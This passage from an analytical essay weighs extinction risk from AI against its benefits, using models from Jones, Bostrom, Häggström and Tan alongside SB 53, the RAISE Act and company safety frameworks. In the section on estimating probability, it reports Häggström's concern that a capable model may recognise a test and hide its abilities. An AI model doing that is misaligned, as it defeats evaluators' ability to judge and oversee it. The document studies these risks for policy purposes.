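The added risk comes to 0.001 × 8 billion, or 8 million expected deaths. With no extra weight, the company should release the system only if that would save more than 8 million lives. With k = 10, each death in the catastrophe counts ten times, so the threshold rises to 80 million. With α = 1.2, each of the 8 billion deaths counts about 96 times, and the threshold rises to about 765 million.

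These figures treat the deaths from delay as separate losses. Since one decision causes them all, one could instead treat them as a single loss that also gets extra weight. With k = 10, the multiplier is then the same on both sides, and the break-even number of deaths falls back to 8 million. With α = 1.2, the break-even number D satisfies D^1.2 = 0.001 × (8 billion)^1.2, so D is about 25 million.

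| Rule | Lives release must save, counted singly | Lives release must save, counted as one loss |
|---|---|---|
| No extra weight | 8 million | 8 million |
| Fixed weight (k = 10, T = one million) | 80 million | 8 million |
| Magnitude-based weight (α = 1.2) | 765 million | 25 million |
| Rank-based weight (r(p) = p²) | 16 million | 16 million |
| Absolute priority for preventing extinction | no number is enough | no number is enough |

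Deaths scattered across the world over several years don't overwhelm hospitals or bring down governments, so anyone who uses extra weight to account for social breakdown shouldn't apply it to these deaths.

Extra weight changes how long a planner should be willing to delay deployment to avoid the 0.1% risk. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the world's deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. If the system would prevent one in ten of them, a planner who applies no extra weight should accept a delay of up to 1.3 years. With k = 10, the limit is about 13 years. With α = 1.2, it is 123 years if the deaths from delay are counted separately and about four years if they are counted as one loss.

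Under absolute priority for preventing extinction, the company may release the system only if waiting carries at least as high a chance of extinction as releasing it. If release carries a 0.1% chance of extinction, and waiting carries the same chance because of an engineered pandemic that the system would prevent, the company should release the system because of the lives it would save. If the pandemic's chance of killing everyone were 0.09%, the company would have to wait even if a billion people died because of the delay, although nobody can estimate either risk precisely enough to tell these two cases apart.

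The verdict also depends on which harm has priority. If the priority is to prevent any loss of a million or more lives, and 8 million deaths from delay count as one loss, then waiting makes a catastrophe certain. Absolute priority would then require the company to release the system.

Published estimates of the risk from AI are far above 0.1%, though they cover AI development as a whole rather than a single release. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that leading researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes much higher. The debate reached the public after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged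 current models low-risk. His two judgments are compatible if most of the danger comes from systems that nobody has built yet.

If a single release carried a 10% risk of killing everyone, then even with no extra weight it would have to save 800 million lives to offset the expected deaths, which is about as many people as die worldwide in 13 years.

### Trading extinction risk for growth

Saved lives are only part of what AI might bring. The economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, worked out how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. In the simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year it runs, a figure Jones made up for illustration. A planner chooses how long to run it:

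1. A year of life is worth about $250,000 to an average American, who consumes about $40,000 a year. A year of life is therefore worth about six years' consumption.
2. Another year of AI adds 10% to consumption and brings a 1% chance of losing everything. The planner should continue until a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because a 1% chance of losing it then exactly offsets the gain.
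3. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters relatively more. The utility curvature sets how quickly this happens.

With a curvature of 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar. The planner then stops after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the total extinction risk is 33%. With a curvature of 2, the value Weitzman used, the planner stops after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen 57% and the total risk is 4%. With a curvature of 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, at a total risk of 2%.

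If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, the planner would never turn the AI on, because doing so would be worthwhile only if a year of life were worth less than five years' consumption, and it is already worth six years' consumption.

Jones also considered a risk that people face only once, when they adopt the technology. The planner compares 2% growth without AI to 10% growth with it, or to immediate infinite consumption. AI might also halve death rates, which in the model doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table shows the highest extinction risk the planner would accept.

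| Utility curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With a curvature above 1, there is a limit to how good life can be in any year, so even infinite consumption adds little. Longer lives avoid this limit by adding more good years. Extinction takes away good years too, so longer lives can justify a much larger risk than higher consumption can.

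Giving the distant future more weight can raise or lower the limit on acceptable extinction risk. If AI doesn't lengthen lives, the limit falls towards zero as that weight increases, because extinction would destroy more value. If AI halves death rates, the limit rises above 90% in Jones's example, because every later generation would also live longer.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, modelled a wider range of AI takeovers, including some in which extinction comes much later. They also found that, with the ceiling, a planner who cannot eliminate the risk may prefer not to develop such AI at all. If the ceiling is removed, enormous wealth can outweigh the chance of extinction, though the planner would still pay a great deal to reduce it.

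Jones's planner gives catastrophe no extra weight, so it treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people feel these are not equivalent, and that their view could lower the acceptable risk. But raising the curvature from about 1 to 2 already cuts the acceptable risk from 35% to 4.9% without giving catastrophe any extra weight.

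### Paying to make AI safer

A government may be able to reduce the risk from AI rather than either accept it or give up AI. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) begins with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per person.

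Spending that much makes sense only if it reduces the risk enough. Jones assumes a 1% extinction risk over the next ten years, half of which no amount of spending could remove, and assumes that spending a full year's output would eliminate half of the rest. On these assumptions, and counting only people alive now, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

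Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different values, including extinction risks from zero to 2%. The optimal level of spending averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% of output in about 65% of the runs. It was zero in about 33%, where the risk was low or spending did little to reduce it.

One of Jones's zero-spending cases has an initial risk of 0.1%, the same as in the release example. Here an extra weight of k = 10 would raise recommended spending from zero to 15.8% of output. The model multiplies the risk by the value of the lives at stake, so weighting those lives by ten has the same effect as raising the risk to 1%. A tenfold error in the probability would also change the recommendation this much.

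The economist Chevalier (2025), commenting on the paper in *Existential AI risk*, points out that Jones values extinction as the sum of individual deaths, and uses asteroid defence to test whether governments act as if they agree. By Chevalier's rough estimate, the United States has spent at most $3 billion on planetary defence and lowered the chance of losing its population over ten years by about 12 in a million. With 340 million people, that saves about 4,080 expected lives, at a cost of about $0.75 million each. Jones's comparable value of life is $7.5 million, so the government has acted as though k were 0.1.

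This doesn't show that Americans consider extinction less bad than the deaths it would cause. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, 60% of adults wanted asteroid defence to be NASA's top priority. People may struggle to judge such small probabilities. Each country is also tempted to leave the expense to others, since deflecting an asteroid protects everybody, and the same temptation exists with AI.

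### Bostrom's case against a long delay

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for an illness that would otherwise be fatal. Everyone now alive will die within decades without it, and it might cure ageing. In the simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence succeeds, their yearly risk of death stays at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

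(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%.

The 97% figure compares launching immediately with never launching, so it isn't evidence against waiting for better safety. It counts only people alive now and values a person's thousandth year as much as their next year. It also depends heavily on the assumption of 1,400 years of life. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

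Bostrom's model gives no extra weight to catastrophe. Bostrom writes in a footnote that the risk could stand for the expected share of people who die. A 97% chance of extinction therefore counts the same in the model as the certain death of 97% of people, with the rest living for 1,400 years. Most people would be horrified by a plan to kill 97% of humanity so that the others could live longer. Anyone who values future generations has reason to think the 97% chance of extinction is even worse, because the surviving 3% could have children.

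An analyst can add extra weight to these models by multiplying what people lose if everyone dies by some factor and leaving the gains unchanged. The highest acceptable odds of extinction, meaning the chance of extinction divided by the chance of survival, then fall by the same factor.

| Benefits if AI succeeds | No extra weight | k = 10 | α = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones: 10% growth, curvature 2 | 4.9% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
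| Jones: the same, with half the death rate | 29% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| Bostrom: 60 years of life instead of 40 | 33% | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| Bostrom: 1,400 years of life instead of 40 | 97% | 77% | 26% |

Someone who uses α = 1.2 but expects 1,400-year lives would accept a higher risk than someone who adds no extra weight and expects only fast growth. So a disagreement about whether to deploy AI may have little to do with how bad each side thinks extinction is.

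Bostrom's advice is more cautious when people can choose the launch date. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year. Under Bostrom's formula, the best wait is then about nine years, by which time the risk has fallen to 19%. Another year of research would lower the risk by almost 2 percentage points, but about 2.5% of people would die in that year, most of whom would have survived the launch. If the risk started at 20%, the best wait would be only about eight months.

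In later models, Bostrom allows for people valuing extra years less as their lives get longer, which makes the best wait before deployment longer. Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to matter, because they can then test it directly. The best policy in these models is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years, depending on how the tests go.

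### Gambling with other people's lives

The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares AI developers to a taxi driver who finds a bridge opening for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing the passenger and two family members. Any sensible passenger would refuse. Writing shortly before the release of GPT-5, Häggström argued that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had even more reason for restraint, because nobody knew the probability of disaster, everyone's lives were at stake, and Altman, unlike the driver, had not asked the people he was putting at risk.

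He thinks the present risk from AI, which he puts well into double-digit percentages, is unacceptable even without arguments about expected harm or distant future generations. He calls the 8,000 expected deaths from a one-in-a-million chance of extinction a great many for one product, but he is wary of multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses and doesn't think this figure is enough to forbid a release. He also thinks arguments about distant future generations are unnecessary when AI might kill people alive today.

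Lack of consent is a separate objection. Häggström admits that the medical rule of informed consent doesn't transfer easily, because giving everyone a veto would stop any project that affects many people. He would instead require democratic approval from well-informed voters in elections where AI risk was a central issue.

In *Full speed ahead!*, a 2026 reply to Bostrom, Häggström calls for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, and objects that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. He also objects that Bostrom considers only people alive today, and focuses mostly on their well-being rather than what they want. Many people care about future generations, and Häggström expects most would reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. Bostrom says that his paper leaves out future people, but Häggström thinks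 this lets him publish a case for haste while disclaiming its conclusions.

The objection about future people is strong, because including them could reverse Bostrom's result. Lack of consent is a reason not to impose a risk on people, but it applies just as much when the risk is to one person. Counting each death ten times doesn't make up for the lack of consent, and k would be no smaller if a well-informed majority agreed to the risk. People with fatal illnesses haven't consented to a delay either, though many would say that exposing someone to a new danger needs more justification than failing to rescue them from an existing one.

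### Risks that add up over releases

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest extinction risk a person would accept in return for advanced AI. His own is 2%, partly because AI might protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström won't name his, but says it is far below what he thinks the current risk is.

Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each release separately. If 2% is acceptable for one model, it would seem to be acceptable for the next one and for every competitor's. When each release carries an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving n of them is 0.98^n:

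| Releases | Chance of extinction by then |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 34 | 49.7% |
| 35 | 50.7% |

To keep the total risk of 35 releases at 2%, each release could carry a risk of no more than about 0.058%. Extra weight lowers the limit for each release but doesn't cap the total risk. A company that lowered its limit from 2% to 0.2% because of a k of 10 would still reach a 50% chance of extinction after 347 releases at that limit. A limit has to cover all releases together, and somebody has to divide the allowed risk among companies that have no reason to leave any of it for their rivals.

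The calculation overstates the total risk if the risks are linked. Suppose the 2% is the chance that a safety method shared by all the models is fundamentally flawed, and the flaw would become apparent at the first release. Surviving that release would then be evidence that the method works, and 35 releases would carry little more risk than one. But surviving early releases is weak evidence if the danger appears only in more capable models.

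### What risk the public accepts

The psychologist Noetel (2026) reports on a 2025 survey of 933 Australians in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*. In the survey, 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, and 80% said they would support delaying advanced AI by ten years if that cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Half would not accept even a 1% risk in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

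Supporting the delay doesn't require any extra weight. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, cutting its chance by 4.5 percentage points saves 360 million expected lives. About 620 million people die in ten years, so the delay saves more lives than it loses unless AI would prevent more than 58% of those deaths.

The answers about the 1% risk are more striking. If people have 40 years left on average, a 1% risk takes 0.4 years from each of them in expectation, while the offer would add almost 20. If only years of life matter, refusing the offer implies a weight of about 50 or more on the catastrophe. But respondents may also have been thinking of future generations, or may have doubted the benefits. Only 23% trusted technology companies to make AI safe.

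Many people who expect AI to cause human extinction don't treat the risk as urgent. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27% thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. These polls show that the public wants caution, but they are no better than the accident surveys for choosing k or α.

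### Correcting the probability instead

AI developers can't reliably estimate the risk of releasing a model. Häggström argues that no finite set of tests can cover everything a model will meet in use, and that a capable model may recognise a test and hide what it can do. Developers also profit from releasing models, and Häggström worries that ambition makes intelligent people believe what suits them. He thinks developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a model.

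These are good reasons to distrust a low estimate, but they support raising the probability more directly than raising the weight. Suppose a developer puts the risk at 0.1%, and an outside reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that the developer's methods are badly wrong and the risk is really 5%. The reviewer's estimate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or 0.59%. Even with no extra weight, the release must now save 47 million lives instead of 8 million. Also applying a k of 10 because of the same doubts would count them twice, just as a weight can count social breakdown twice.

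An extra weight is also a poor defence against self-interest if the developer estimates the probability of harm. Lowering that estimate from 1% to 0.1% cancels a weight of 10. Independent estimates and a burden of proof on the developer are harder to get around.

Extinction is irreversible, which can be a reason to wait even without extra weight, as in the pesticide example. But delay can increase catastrophic risks. Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could drive AI work underground or into the military, and that it would prolong the world's exposure to dangers that better AI might reduce.

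Extra weight also applies to catastrophes that advanced AI could help prevent. Suppose a release that adds a 0.1% chance of extinction would also cut the chance of a pandemic that kills 2 billion people by 0.3 percentage points. The release would cause 8 million expected deaths and prevent 6 million, so without extra weight it would have to save another 2 million lives in other ways to break even. It would have to save 20 million with a fixed weight of k = 10, and about 330 million with a weight that grows with the size of the harm (α = 1.2). If the release cut the chance of the pandemic by 0.5 points instead, this benefit would outweigh the added extinction risk without extra weight or with k = 10, but not with α = 1.2.

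The strongest reason to focus on probabilities is that estimates of them vary so widely. Noetel reports that forecasters with good track records put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 between 2% and 12%, while AI researchers and company heads range from 2% to 25%. The top of the second range is 12.5 times the bottom, a larger factor than k = 10. Chevalier notes that some experts' estimates of extinction from AI are as low as the yearly risk from asteroids, which is about 1 in 20,000 for a local disaster and 1 in 700,000 for one that might end civilisation. A 20% risk is 4,000 times the higher of those figures, while even α = 1.2 multiplies the harm of extinction by only 96.

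Better information might narrow the range. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey in which the AI experts least familiar with safety research were the least worried about catastrophe. That doesn't show which group is right, since people who already fear AI may be more likely to study its dangers.

Extra weight can still change the decision when experts roughly agree on the probability, as it did for spending against a 0.1% risk. But if one adviser puts the risk of a release at 1 in 100,000 and another puts it at 5%, the release would have to save 80,000 lives by the first estimate and 400 million by the second to justify the risk, even without extra weight. A government would learn more by finding out why the advisers disagree than by debating whether k should be 5 or 10.

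### Whether extra weight would slow a race

The discussion so far has assumed that the decision-maker is free to wait, but a developer or state that expects a rival to go ahead is in a different position. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) models two states racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. In the model, the first state to deploy it safely wins nearly everything, and a catastrophe hurts both states equally, whoever causes it.

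Suppose winning is worth 100, deployment costs 5, and there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that costs each state 2,000. The expected results for a state are:

- if it deploys first: 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 2,000 − 5 = −115
- if its rival deploys first: −0.1 × 2,000 = −200

Deploying is better by 85, although both states would be better off if neither deployed. If they gave the catastrophe a weight of 10, the results would be −1,915 for deploying and −2,000 for not deploying, so deploying would still be better by 85. The harm from the catastrophe counts equally against both choices, so it cancels out however large it is. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the cases where states deploy despite an expected loss, and this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

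Extra weight can even speed up the race, because it gives a state more reason to deploy first if it thinks its rival's system is more dangerous than its own. Suppose a state thinks its own system has a 10% chance of causing the catastrophe and its rival's has a 15% chance. Letting the rival go first is worth −300, and deploying is better by 185. With a weight of 10, this advantage rises to 1,085.

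Tan's remedies change what each state gains or loses. If the states split the prize equally, deploying first is worth −160 and waiting is worth −155, so each prefers to wait. A penalty that only the deploying state pays would also work, because it doesn't cancel out when a state compares deploying with waiting. Nobody could collect the penalty after an extinction, but Tan argues that it would still deter states, since they can't know in advance whether a failure would be that severe.

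*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion from different assumptions. In its model, two states each choose whether to race or to pause and make their system completely safe. If a state races and wins, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe. A state that pauses is less likely to win but still can. The model measures the harm of a catastrophe, C, relative to the value of winning safely, which is 1.

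When the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give the following results:

- If C is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state prefers to pause if the other does, but to race if the other races.
- If C is above about 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

In this model, extra weight could stop the race. A state that thinks a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good has a C of 1 and will race, but an extra weight of k = 10 raises its C to 10, so it will pause.

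The models disagree because pausing reduces the danger in only one of them. Tan assumes that the rival will deploy anyway, at the same risk, so a state that holds back makes nobody safer. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses may still win with a safe system, and its rival may pause too. Tan's assumptions fit the last stage of a race, when a rival is about to deploy. Extra weight is more likely to affect states' choices earlier, when each can still respond to the other's restraint.

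Even then, governments would have to act on the weight. Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see loss of control as costly, and point to the international safety summits and government AI safety institutes set up since 2023. But in September 2025, Chevalier observed that the US Congress's and president's budgets for 2026 kept up spending on asteroid defence and cut spending on AI risk.

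## How AI laws and company rules draw the line at severe harm

Lawmakers and AI companies already treat the largest harms differently, but they use thresholds rather than a multiplier or an exponent. They set a level of harm, sometimes in deaths or dollars, and specify duties for risks that cross it. Whether a threshold gives catastrophes extra weight depends on what those duties require a company to do.

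### The state laws

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. According to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

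Most of SB 53's duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a summary of their assessments with each new model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law sets no level of risk at which a company must hold a model back, but a company that promises in its own framework to hold models back can be penalized for breaking that promise.

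The amended version of New York's RAISE Act, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It defines catastrophic risk the same way as California's law (Future of Privacy Forum, *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2026), but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The version that the legislature first passed barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an "unreasonable risk" of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amended Act does not include this ban. Illinois has also passed a law based on transparency and incident reports, according to American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

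### Why a trigger is not a weight

Suppose three AI models each carry one serious risk, of a kind that SB 53 covers:

| Model | Worst incident | Chance | Expected deaths | Catastrophic risk under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 deaths | 50% | 20 | no |
| B | 60 deaths | 1% | 0.6 | yes |
| C | 8 billion deaths | 1% | 80 million | yes |

The developers of B and C have to assess and report these risks, and the developer of A does not, although A has 33 times the expected deaths of B. This isn't absurd, because SB 53 only determines which risks a company has to examine and describe. It doesn't rank the models, and it leaves the company to decide whether to release its model. An extra weight, by contrast, determines how large a benefit would justify a risk.

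Someone who gives catastrophic harms no extra weight can still support the law, because safety assessments cost money and are most likely to be worth it where a great many people could die. At $8 million per life, a $4 million assessment is worth its cost if it prevents 0.5 expected deaths.

The line at 50 is arbitrary. An earlier draft of SB 53 put it at 100 deaths, according to a California State Assembly analysis, with the same $1 billion threshold for damage. In the final law, an incident that kills exactly 50 people is below the line, while one that seriously injures 51 and kills nobody is above it. Crossing the line only means that the company must write about one more risk. If the line were instead the threshold for a fixed weight of 10, the 51st death would add 460 to the score, worth $3.7 billion. The law also covers some much smaller harms, since a developer must report any loss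 of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury.

The words "single incident" could matter more. If a model escaped its developer's control and caused 20 separate accidents with five deaths each, it would kill 100 people without any one accident reaching the threshold. The developer would still have to report the accidents, but its published framework would not have had to cover the risk.

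SB 53 has no separate category for extinction, so a risk of 51 deaths brings the same duties, deadlines and maximum penalty as a risk of 8 billion. California's legislature stated that safety would depend partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", and New York's bill repeats this. Taken literally, this means care should rise in direct proportion to expected harm (an exponent of 1), with no extra weight for the largest harms. But the phrase is in the legislature's findings, and neither law requires proportional care.

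Neither law sets a minimum probability for a "material" risk, so one Californian company could decide that a one-in-10,000 chance of a mass killing is material while its competitor decides that it isn't. Britain's criterion for industrial accidents also starts at 50 deaths, but it includes a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year.

### Company frameworks and the EU code

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets its line much higher than California does. The framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it chose a high bar so that the worst risks get "attention commensurate with their magnitude", and that its safeguards also address many smaller harms. But it applies the same standard to all harms above the bar. Safeguards should "sufficiently minimize" the risk, whether a model could help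 to kill 3,000 people or everyone.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. A critique of the update, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found it very unclear how much assurance would be enough. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". One more release may add little danger if people can already use an equivalent model, but each company could then use the previous release to justify its own, and the total risk would keep growing.

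In May 2026, OpenAI added a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to show how it meets SB 53 and the EU code, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The new document combines the two vocabularies and counts "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm" as systemic risks.

Anthropic gives no number of deaths. In the version that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and leaves SB 53's definition to other documents. The closest it comes to a figure is a footnote that defines new biological and chemical weapons as those that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. The pandemic had killed an estimated 22 million people by September 2022 (Phillips-Robins, 2022, *Catastrophic Risk,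 Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*), which is 440,000 times California's threshold.

The policy is far more exact about capabilities. Anthropic will consider AI research automated if, for example, its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Developers should then make a "strong argument" that nobody will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing their models. Anthropic doesn't specify how large an increase in probability would count as significant.

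The earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) came closer to a bar. It committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk "below acceptable levels". As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, this included a commitment to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Restraint is useless in Tan's model of a race because of much the same assumption. The company now publishes reports on whether its models' benefits justify their risks. This resembles cost-benefit analysis, but the policy doesn't specify whether a death in a catastrophe counts for more than any other.

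The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework is also based on capabilities. It lists "critical capability levels" at which a model could do severe harm without extra safeguards, and describes the harm in words. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, leaves each company that signs it to write its own criteria for acceptable systemic risk. The company may go ahead with a model only if it judges that the risks meet those criteria.

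| Rule | Harm threshold | What follows | Tolerable risk stated | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | Assess, publish, report | No | Trigger for duties |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | The same | The same, with faster incident reports | No | Trigger for duties |
| EU code | No figure | No release if the company finds the risk unacceptable | Each company sets its own | Bar, at a level the company chooses |
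| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Safeguards before release | No | Bar, with exceptions |
| Anthropic | No figure | A case for safety, and a report weighing risks against benefits | No | Trigger, then balancing |
| Google DeepMind | No figure | Extra safeguards | No | Trigger for duties |

None of these rules uses a fixed weight or one that grows with the number of deaths. The two bars also don't give absolute priority to preventing catastrophe, because "acceptable" and "sufficiently" both allow some risk of it. The company that wants to release the model decides how much.

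### Putting a probability beside the harm

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a more exact standard in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). A capability threshold describes what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a pathogen. A risk threshold is the highest acceptable probability of a given amount of harm. They recommended that companies define risk thresholds and use them to set capability thresholds. They said companies should base release decisions mainly on capabilities for now, because risk estimates are too unreliable. They also thought that regulators, rather than companies, should eventually set the risk thresholds.

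Extra weight would become visible in such a system as soon as a regulator set limits for two sizes of harm. Suppose the limit for an incident with 1,000 deaths is 1 in 10,000 a year. The limits for larger incidents then depend on the weight:

| Deaths | No extra weight | Fixed weight (k = 10, T = one million) | Magnitude-based weight (α = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
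| 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 40 million |
| 8 billion | 1 in 80 billion | 1 in 800 billion | 1 in 1.9 trillion |

A regulator who set the limit in the second row at 1 in 100 million would be counting each of those deaths ten times, even if nobody had discussed a multiplier. No developer of a highly capable system could show that the system met any of the limits in the bottom row. For extinction, a regulator would therefore have to either tolerate far more risk than the limit for smaller accidents implies or forbid the system, whichever column's limit applied.

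Developers might get better estimates from probabilistic risk assessment, a method used in the nuclear and aerospace industries that Wisakanto and colleagues proposed adapting to AI in 2025. Analysts trace each path from a hazard to a harm and estimate the probability of every step. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a group tries to build a weapon with a model's help, a 5% chance that it gets past the safeguards, and a 2% chance that the attack then kills 1,000 people. Multiplying these gives 1 in 10,000, exactly at the limit. But if each figure could be three times too high or too low, the true risk could be anywhere between 1 in 370 and 1 in 270,000. The calculation doesn't settle whether to release the model, but it shows which step most needs better evidence and lets an outside reviewer challenge each number separately.

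### A scale that stops at one million deaths

When there is little data, analysts often ask experts. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds, seeing one another's reasons and revising their answers. They estimated each risk's chance of causing harm at each of five levels by late 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", means more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or comparable damage to things like democracy. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level if companies and governments carry on as they are. With practical safety measures, five risks still had a chance above 10%.

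The scale has no level above catastrophic, so an expert who expects a 1% chance of 1.1 million deaths would give the same answer as one who expects a 1% chance of extinction, although the first means 11,000 expected deaths and the second 80 million. Nobody can therefore calculate the expected harm from these results or apply a weight that grows with the size of the harm. A fixed weight with T set at one million deaths would fit the scale better, but the top level also includes financial losses that may be much less serious than a million deaths.

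Converting the money into deaths at $8 million each shows how far apart the two halves of a threshold can be:

| Threshold | In deaths | In money | The money as deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | more than 50 | $1 billion | 125 |
| OpenAI's severe harm | thousands | hundreds of billions of dollars | 25,000 (for $200 billion) |
| Top level of the expert survey | more than 1 million | $100 billion | 12,500 |

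In the survey, the financial loss that counts as catastrophic is equivalent to only an eightieth of the number of deaths that does. COVID-19 cost the United States alone about 160 times that amount. So a 10% chance of catastrophe could mean a 10% chance of a bad financial crisis. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, and that the examples at each level may not be equally bad. They suggest, for instance, that permanent authoritarian rule might belong at the same level as more than 100 million deaths.

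Another problem with ranking the risks by their average level is that it counts the largest disasters for far less than their expected harm, which is the opposite of extra weight. The level below catastrophic covers up to a million deaths, and the one below that covers 1 to 99 casualties. A coin toss between 50 deaths and 8 billion averages out to the middle of these three levels, so it would rank equal to 200 certain deaths. The survey's two worst risks tie at an average of 3.49 out of 5, although the experts gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of catastrophe and competition between developers 16.6%. The separate chance of catastrophe is a better guide, and it would be better still if the scale had further levels for 100 million deaths and for extinction.

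### Cost-benefit analysis or precaution

A US agency that wrote rules for AI would have to decide what to do with estimates like these. In 2022, Phillips-Robins proposed an amendment to Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guide to weighing the costs and benefits of federal regulations. Under the amendment, agencies would apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to catastrophic and existential risks, quantify them where possible, and also explain them fully in words. Accompanying principles would tell agencies not to ignore a risk merely because its probability falls below some arbitrary level.

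Phillips-Robins considers using the precautionary principle instead, but rejects it as unjustified in theory, unclear in practice and unlikely to displace a method that agencies have used for decades. The principle's supporters say that nobody can give probabilities for some catastrophes. Phillips-Robins answers, following the economist Milton Friedman, that people act as if they had probabilities because they cannot avoid choosing. Someone who says the chance of a terrorist attack on the New York subway is unknowable, but still takes the subway to work, must think the chance is very low.

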